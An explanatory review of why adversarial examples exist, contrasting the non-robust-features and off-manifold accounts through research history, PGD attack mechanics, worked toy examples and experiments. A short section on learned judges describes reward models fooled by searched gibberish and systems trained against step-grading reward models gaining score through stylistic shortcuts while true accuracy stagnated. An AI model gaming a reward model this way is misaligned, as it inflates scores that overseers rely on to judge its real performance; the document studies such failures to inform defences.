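# Non-robust features and off-manifold errors as explanations of adversarial optimization

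## Adversarial search and the two explanations of it

An adversarial example is an input altered, or built by search, so that a trained model gives it an answer a person would call wrong. In the best-known kind, changes too small for people to notice make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, for example as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such examples for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and made one from every image they tried.

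In adversarial optimization, a program varies an input, usually by following gradients, to raise the score that a fixed model gives it. The model may be an image classifier, CLIP (which scores how well a picture fits a caption), or a reward model (which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can push the chatbot towards higher scores). Any trained model used this way is a learned judge. The search usually ends with an input that the judge scores highly and a person would reject.

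Researchers have two main explanations of why adversarial search works. One is that the search exploits non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. The other is that it reaches off-manifold inputs, which are unlike any training data and for which the model's output is arbitrary.

### How the search works

A classifier computes its answer from weights θ and an image x, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. After training, the weights are fixed, but the loss still depends on x. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives how fast the loss would rise for each pixel if that pixel became slightly brighter.

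Moving the image along this gradient makes the classifier's prediction worse. A large move would also visibly change the picture, so an attacker usually limits the norm of the perturbation δ to at most ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps on the brightness scale.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small perturbations are enough. A perturbation δ changes a linear score w·x by w·δ. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the n weights have average absolute value m, the score changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Their attack takes one such step, using the signs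 of the gradient instead of the signs of the weights.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255 is a typical setting. To aim at a particular wrong class, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising it for the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

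The same paper treats defence as a two-stage game in which the defender chooses θ to minimize the average, over the data, of the highest loss any allowed δ can cause. In practice, adversarial training does this by running PGD on the training images, keeping the correct labels, and updating the weights on the results. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly and 0.7% under an 8/255 attack, while the adversarially trained one classified 87.8% and 61.6% correctly.

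Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, search without a budget and start from random noise instead of a photograph. They climb the gradient of the log-probability of a chosen class, clip every pixel back to the range 0 to 1, and stop once the network's confidence passes 90%. The resulting image can still look like noise.

### What each account claims

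A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and almost every random setting of them looks like static. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 independent directions. The data manifold is this thin region of realistic inputs, and ordinary training never tests a classifier outside it.

In the off-manifold account, adversarial search succeeds by leaving the region where natural data lie. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail elsewhere. One way this can happen is that training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight whose input is always zero keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a general version of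 this for two-layer networks whose data lie in a linear subspace. The weights keep their initial values in directions perpendicular to the subspace, so the output stays sensitive to those directions, and under further conditions a small push along one of them changes the classification. Real data can also have directions without variation, such as the background pixels that are constant across the handwritten characters in the EMNIST dataset.

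*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions for the features account. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. According to the features account, adversarial search succeeds by flipping such features. Training does not penalize their use, because any useful feature, robust or not, lowers the ordinary loss.

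The features account explains why the model responds to a pattern, while the off-manifold account describes where the altered input lies relative to real data, so both can be true of the same image. Suppose a perturbation gives a photograph of a dog a faint texture that is found in real photographs of cats. The texture predicts the label "cat", and the altered image is off the manifold because no real photograph of a dog contains that texture.

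The people in the dispute mostly accept this. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that their findings do not exclude other causes. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, lists "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the gradient as the sum of a part along the manifold, which carries features of the target class, and a random part pointing off it. The two sides still disagree about how much of a given failure each part explains. Some failures are plain mistakes on realistic inputs, and explaining them requires neither account. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found some of these by searching only among images that a generative model could produce, and argued that they are ordinary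 generalization errors.

### Two worlds with the same attack

A two-number example shows how different causes can produce the same attack. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the classifier outputs the sign of x₁ + 40x₂.

In World A, x₁ is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1, and x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. x₂ is small but very informative. Alone, it gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for x₁. The weights (1, 40) are the best possible for these data. The score averages 5 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2.24, so accuracy is 98.7%. An attacker allowed an L2 perturbation of 0.2 moves the input against the weights and shifts the score by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²), or about 8. The average score falls from 5 to −3, and accuracy falls to 9.0%.

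In World B, x₁ behaves as before, but x₂ is always 0 and its weight of 40 is an accident of training. Accuracy is 84.1%, all of it due to x₁. The same perturbation lowers the average score from 1 to −7, and roughly one point in a trillion is still classified correctly.

In both worlds the gradient is (1, 40), and the attack on a point with label +1 lowers x₁ by 0.005 and x₂ by 0.2. Someone who had only the classifier and the attack could not tell the worlds apart, because the difference is in the data. In World A the attack moves x₂ from 0.1, typical of one class, to −0.1, typical of the other. In World B it moves x₂ to −0.2, a value that never occurs in the data.

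*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the robust usefulness of a linear feature as its correlation with the label minus ε times its sensitivity to perturbation. In World A, this is 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57 for x₁ and about 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 for x₂, so x₂ is a non-robust feature. In World B, x₂ is not correlated with anything.

Setting the weight on x₂ to zero raises accuracy under attack to 78.8% in both worlds. This repair does not lower clean accuracy in World B, but in World A clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to 84.1%. Crawford and colleagues measured the same kind of loss after adversarial training.

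1,600 dead inputs with random weights of about 1 each make a model as vulnerable to an L2 attack as one dead input with a weight of 40, so the example is less contrived than it may look. An attack can also exploit a predictive pattern and leave the manifold at the same time. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁/10, x₂ predicts the label, but shifting x₂ alone produces a pair that no real data point could match.

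### Four tests

Four experiments can distinguish the worlds. They test whether the attack transfers to a separately trained model and fools it too, whether a new model can learn from the attacked inputs, whether averaging several judges helps, and whether keeping inputs realistic helps. The accuracies below follow from the numbers above, with World B's accident spread over 1,600 idle inputs.

| Test | World A | World B |
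|---|---|---|
| Show the attacked points to a second, separately trained model | 9% | about 84% |
| Train a new model on attacked points labelled with the wrong class, then test it on normal points | 91% | 16% |
| Attack the average of 100 separately trained models | 9% | about 57% |
| Confine the attack to values that occur in the data | 9% | 79% |

Adversarial examples transfer between models in World A because the data determine the weights, so a second model ends up with nearly the same ones. In World B each model makes its own accidental errors, and a perturbation built for one model is close to a random perturbation for another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares this to different hastily written programs, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many adversarial examples fool networks with other designs, and even networks trained on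 entirely separate data.

That supports the features account, though less than it may seem to, since models trained in similar ways could share some accidents. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also warn that at a budget of 16/255 an attack may fool a second model just by degrading the image. Small budgets bias the evidence the other way. Crawford and colleagues tested successful attacks on one network against four copies trained from different random starting weights. About 40% of the attacks barely moved the copies' average output at 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. A model can evidently have both weaknesses, and the size of the perturbation affects which one an attack uses.

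The learning test is the relabelling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran on real images in May 2019. In World A, the attacked x₂ matches the wrong label but x₁ does not. Training gives weights near (−1, 40), which classify 91% of normal points correctly even though every training label was wrong. In World B, the new model relies on inputs that are zero in normal data and on whatever it learned from x₁, which now points the wrong way. Engstrom and colleagues likewise argued that a model that learns from attacks on a meaningless direction should fail on real data.

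Averaging independent models shrinks their accidental weights because these partly cancel. With 100 models, the combined length of the accidental weights falls from 40 to about 4. Averaging does not shrink a weight that every model learned from the data.

Realism is the hardest test to interpret. Confining the search to values found in the data removes the problem in World B but not the one in World A. However, it also helps in the mixed case, where the pattern is predictive, so when it helps we learn where the bad inputs lie but not why the model responded to them. Direct measurements of location have the same limit. Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary attacks on images of letters and digits had moved from the manifold. The distance was almost the full length of the perturbation, as would happen if the attacks had moved away at a right angle. This is good evidence about where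 those inputs lie, but not about whether the perturbations contained predictive patterns.

### Why it matters for learned judges

Training a chatbot against a reward model, or tuning images to raise their CLIP score, is adversarial optimization even if no one intends an attack. If the scoring model's errors resemble off-manifold errors, two fairly easy remedies are to average the scores of several models and to penalize outputs that stray from familiar data. If the errors instead come from non-robust features, averaging won't remove them because the models will share them, and realistic outputs will exploit them. The developer then has to change what the scoring model learned, which may reduce its accuracy.

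Recent failures of reward models do not clearly favor one world over the other. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) produced nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored above reference answers written by GPT-5. Random nonsense scored badly, so being unlike the training data is not enough to earn a high score. That is also true in World B, where a random push along the idle inputs hardly changes the score and only a search finds the direction that changes it substantially. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes something closer to World A in models that grade reasoning step by step. Systems trained against these models reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from stylistic shortcuts.

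## 2013 to 2018: errors outside the data

Between 2013 and 2018, most explanations of adversarial examples placed the errors in regions with no training data. They gave different reasons why such regions lie so close to ordinary images. Experiments in 2018 found errors among realistic inputs too.

### From rare pockets to straight lines

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" of input space, so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so widespread that one lies near every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

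Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite sign. It would pass any random test, yet every test point would have errors arbitrarily close to it. The example does not explain why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested the stacked nonlinear layers of deep networks as a cause, and had calculated the most that each layer of the image classifier AlexNet could amplify a small change. Multiplied together, the eight limits allow an amplification of almost 800,000, but they acknowledged that a high limit does not mean such amplification happens.

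A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that the cause was networks behaving too much like linear models. They moved an image of a handwritten digit along the sign of its gradient and plotted the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches instead of isolated points. In its summary of earlier proposals, *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites such dense regions as evidence against the pocket explanation.

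Suppose, for example, that a linear score for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change every pixel value by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one of the same size.

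This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise but fail under an attack of the same size, and why training on noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly perturbed images from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Training on attacked images cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The linear explanation was also an early off-manifold account. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, so the model becomes more confident where there is less training data. The same extrapolation leads networks to confidently classify images of pure noise.

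The weak point is that a shift of 0.96 changes the label only if real images lie close enough to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other, and the number of pixels does not determine that distance. If two classes differ by 0.25 at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight, their scores differ by about 7.7 and a shift of 0.96 would rarely change the label. If the pixels instead vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.14, which is much smaller than the shift.

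Tanay and Griffin made a similar objection and tested it. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels, then trained one linear classifier on the original images and another on the enlarged ones. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either classifier on 99% of test images took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. They also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by repainting the right half, which a person would notice.

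*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the premise of the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would usually share a region, but the attack direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. A network's output can still be nearly linear along a path through many regions, so this result is stronger evidence against strict linearity than against the idea that small changes add up.

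### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric cause instead. Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance and still separate the classes, because no image lies far enough in that direction to end up on the wrong side. But the tilted boundary passes close to all the images, so a small change in the right direction moves an image across it.

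In their worked example, the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Rotating the classifier's weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the high-variance axis changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. The distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of that angle, so the rotation cuts it to about a sixth.

World B in the two-number example is an extreme case, because the tilt towards x₂ does not affect any real data point. World A has almost the same geometry, but there the tilt makes the classifier much more accurate. A low-variance direction can therefore carry a lot of information about the label or none.

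Tanay and Griffin allowed for both possibilities. They measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. Up to some angle, more tilt can improve accuracy on new images, and they regarded the resulting adversarial examples as a tradeoff for that accuracy. Beyond that angle, more tilt only fits the classifier to chance patterns in the training set. They noted that the useful angle can in theory approach 90°, and in World A the best possible classifier is tilted by 83°.

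They trained linear classifiers on real 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. The angle was about 4° under the strongest penalty and 83° under the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. As the penalty weakened past that point, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the perturbations changed from smudges resembling an average 3 minus an average 7 into fine noise.

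That noise looked like the perturbations that fool deep networks, so they hypothesized that overfitting causes adversarial examples in deep networks. Later evidence went against this hypothesis. When Stutz and colleagues gave networks more training images, test error fell but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The geometric idea lasted longer than the overfitting hypothesis, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along directions of low variance.

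### How many directions lead off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the number of directions leading off the data manifold, called the codimension, matters more than the number of pixels. The codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. If a CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, its codimension is about 3,052.

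To resist every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for any fixed number of images, the share of the tube inside these balls falls to zero as the codimension grows. For a flat manifold of dimension k in a d-dimensional space, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold itself, they give the limit

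share ≤ π^(k/2) · (√k/2)^k · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With k = 20 and d = 3,072, the limit is about 10⁻²⁰. In so many dimensions almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, and a ball reaches that surface only directly above its centre.

Their experiments used two circles, of radius 1 and 3, lying in a plane inside a larger space. As they added empty dimensions, ordinary networks became easier to attack. With a codimension of 1, 88% of the attack perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, and 93% were with a codimension of 500.

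Neither figure shows that the attacks were meaningless. In 501 dimensions, a random direction would fall within 10° of perpendicular more than 99.9% of the time. With a codimension of 1, the perpendicular direction runs straight from one circle towards the other, and position along that line distinguishes the classes.

Empty directions also do not guarantee errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly classified almost all the points that the networks had misclassified, at every codimension. If the data are flat, a perpendicular move adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the closest. A higher codimension leaves more room for mistakes, but whether the model makes them depends on the learning method. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) built on this by replacing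 the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells, the regions closest to each training point, and reported competitive robustness on CIFAR-10.

Stutz and colleagues obtained their right-angle result on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. To make this dataset, which they called FONTS, a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They attacked small convolutional networks using PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they then searched for the closest image that the program could have produced. The search almost always led back to the original image, so nearly the whole perturbation counted as distance from the manifold. They found the same result for 3,837 adversarial examples on EMNIST, where they used 50 neighbouring images to approximate the unknown manifold.

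They attribute the right angle to successful training. If the loss is close to zero for all realistic inputs near an image, moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss, so its gradient must point off the manifold.

The measurement on FONTS is less informative than it seems, however, because the search for the closest realistic image kept the letter and typeface fixed and varied only six numbers. If a 784-pixel image were perturbed at random, its distance from the closest image found by this search would be more than 99% of the perturbation's length. A perturbation that made an A slightly more like a B would also count as leaving the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), which proposed a later off-manifold account, says that the early geometric papers used only synthetic data and small datasets.

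### Errors on realistic inputs

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether search can find errors without leaving the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, they used data whose manifold was known: points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained networks to tell which sphere a point was on, then searched for errors by gradient steps. After each step they rescaled the point to its original radius, which kept the search on the manifold and left the correct label unchanged.

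One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The search still found mistakes, an average of 0.18 away from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on a sphere must be close to most points, whatever the model. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap of errors around a pole has to extend almost to the equator. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

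Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance.

They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly only if 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although well over half of the coefficients were outside that range. The effects of these coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, but a search could find points where they added up. Starting the network from a perfect solution did not help, because further training lowered the average loss but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

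The spheres were a special case in several ways. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the shape of the data does not force networks to be that vulnerable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that the spheres were undersampled, and argued that adversarial examples occur even when a model classifies the whole manifold correctly. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that an idealized model with rotational symmetry built in would make no errors on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) described a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

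Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors on real images as well. For each class they trained a separate generative model, with an encoder that compresses an image into ten numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. To attack a picture of an 8, they encoded it with the model for 8s, changed each number by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. Because the decoder had learned only from 8s, its output should still be an 8. They attacked 2,500 test images. Successful attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

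They regard on-manifold errors as ordinary generalization errors because a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong could have appeared in the test set. If that is right, whatever lowers test error should also make on-manifold attacks fail more often. When they trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell as the number of images rose. Training on correctly labeled on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on normal images, especially when data were scarce. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the generative models matched the data less closely.

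Off-manifold errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Restricting a search to realistic inputs removes many errors, but the search can still find rare errors on realistic inputs, even when 20 million random tests find none. More data did not make ordinary attacks less successful, which suggests that they have a different cause. That cause could be accidental weight on a direction in which the data does not vary, or weight on a fragile pattern that really predicts the label, since more data would remove neither.

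### The same mistakes in separate models

None of these geometric explanations explains transfer well. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. They made the smallest perturbations that fooled one network, then tested them on others. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed images, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of similar size caused error rates of about 2.4%. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates under 3%.

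None of these explanations accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the errors were rare pockets, there would be no reason to expect two networks to have them in the same places. Overfitting to one set of images should not carry over to a network trained on different ones. A high codimension makes transfer more puzzling, because two random directions in a 3,052-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.018, so a push along one barely moves the input along the other. The theorem about spheres limits how far away the errors can be, but two models could still have them in different places.

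Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models share mistakes because networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, with different samples of the data leading to roughly the same weights. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points. When the deep network and the linear model both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network the figure was 54.3%, far above the 11% expected if it had picked evenly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the RBF network was partly linear too, and conceded that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

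An ensemble that averaged the predictions of twelve networks, each trained from different random starting weights, misclassified 91.1% of attacks aimed at all twelve and 87.9% of attacks aimed at only one. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.25, which is a generous limit, but if the networks' errors were independent accidents, averaging should have cancelled far more of them.

The shared weights could still reflect either patterns that predict the label or accidents of similar training. Distinguishing the two required testing whether the perturbations contained information about the classes, and none of the early experiments tested this.

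## May 2019: the case for non-robust features

In May 2019, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT ran the test that the early experiments had left out. They trained new networks on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong to people, then tested the networks on ordinary photographs. The networks classified many of the photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes. In a companion experiment, the researchers made a network harder to attack by changing only its training images.

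They attribute both results to non-robust features, which a classifier has good statistical reason to use.

### Useful features and robust features

With labels y = +1 or −1 and every feature f scaled as before, Ilyas and colleagues write their conditions for useful and robustly useful features as:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

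E is the average over the data, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even with γ = 0. If a feature f correlates negatively with the label, −f is the useful feature.

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights w and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

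L = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

The derivative of L with respect to one weight w_f is −E[ y · f(x) ], the negative of feature f's usefulness. Gradient descent therefore raises each weight in proportion to its feature's usefulness, regardless of what an attacker could do to the feature.

Adversarial training uses the worst loss within the attacker's budget instead. For a classifier with a single, positively weighted feature, the derivative of this loss with respect to the weight is minus the feature's robust usefulness, so training lowers the weight if robust usefulness is negative. In World A of the two-number example, robust usefulness was 0.57 for x₁ and about −0.9 for x₂, so adversarial training would keep x₁ and discard x₂. With several features, the sum does not split as cleanly into one term per feature, because the attacker must choose one perturbation to use against all of them.

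The definition is too broad. Goh pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. The classifier's score in World B, x₁ + 40x₂, is such a mixture. After scaling, it has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, all due to x₁, and an L2 perturbation of 0.2 lowers that to about −5. By the formal definition, World B therefore contains a useful, non-robust feature, even though x₂ is meaningless there. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and answer that their experiments would have failed if the features were such mixtures, so the case for the features account depends more on the experiments than on the definitions.

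Goh also looked for non-robust features in real images, using linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Fine-grained patterns were less robust and less useful than coarse ones, and no single pattern was both fragile and highly useful. But when he added up all the fragile patterns, giving each the sign that matched the label, the total was useful and still fragile. A non-robust feature may be the sum of many weak cues, which would help explain why nobody can point to one in a photograph.

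### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody knows how to delete them from an image directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network's second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and the last layer computes the class from that list. Adversarial training discourages the network from using non-robust features, so g(x) should mostly record robust ones.

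For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random, whatever its class. They then changed this second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its representation close to that of x, minimizing ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the changed image. They added x_r to the new training set with the label y.

Starting from a random image filters out the fragile patterns in x. The random image has fragile patterns of its own, but it was chosen without regard to y, so on average they do not predict y. Only the features that the robust network uses are copied from x. This assumes that the gradient steps do not also change other features, which the experiment could not check directly.

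They trained a network on the new images without adversarial training and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built a second training set the same way, using the representation of an ordinary network instead of a robust one. The last two columns give accuracy under L2 attacks of two sizes.

| Training method and images | Normal test images | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
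|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The training method was the same in the first, third and fourth rows, but accuracy under the smaller attack was 48.2% in one and below 5% in the other two. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not itself make networks robust. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

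A weak attack can make a network look robust when it is not. To rule this out, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests its network with PGD for up to 2,500 steps and with a second attack that uses a different loss. Accuracy under attack levelled off at about 48%.

Engstrom and colleagues later used this result to argue against attributing adversarial examples to a component of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent or a particular kind of network layer. The network in the filtered-image experiment was trained with all of those components and was still much harder to fool, so a full explanation has to include the data.

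The control images mostly looked like the random images they started from, so their labels seemed wrong to a person. The network trained on them still classified 87.7% of normal photographs correctly.

Under the smaller attack, the network trained on filtered images was right on 48% of the original test images, compared with 82.5% for adversarial training, so the filtering was far from complete. Part of this gap came from testing on a different kind of image. Under the same attack, the network was right on 62% of new images filtered in the same way and 77% of its own training images.

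The gap is much wider under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with L∞ attacks, the network trained on filtered images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6% at those strengths.

They also tested whether the remaining weakness came from accidents peculiar to one network. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks left the average output of separately trained copies almost unchanged, so most of the attacks exploited something the copies shared. When they used the new network to build another set of images, those images looked like the ones built with an ordinary network. They concluded that non-robust features had come back. A robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, and an ordinary network trained on the filtered images can pick out the fragile parts again. If so,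 editing the data alone will not make a network robust, because robustness also depends on how the network processes its images.

### Learning from wrong labels

The relabelling experiment tests the perturbations themselves. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then chose a target class t for each training image. They ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss for t, limiting the perturbation to an L2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. They labelled the perturbed image t, so a picture of a dog might look the same as before but be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

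In one version, they picked the target class t at random. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so every aeroplane was labelled "car" and every cat was labelled "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
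| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet if its nine classes were equally common. The networks did far better, although almost all of their training labels would look wrong to a person.

The version with fixed labels is the harder test, for two reasons. The first is that with random labels, the attack can make robust features slightly predictive, so a network could learn from them without using any non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1. Suppose half of the images labelled "cat" are really cats and half are dogs. The attack pushes all of them towards "cat", so the feature is 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, an average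 of +0.1. Among images labelled "dog", the average is −0.1, so the feature now weakly predicts the label in the right direction.

Fixed labels close the loophole because every image labelled "cat" is now a dog, with a feature value of −0.9, and every image labelled "dog" is a cat, with a value of 0.9. A network that relies on this feature will mistake real cats for dogs and real dogs for cats.

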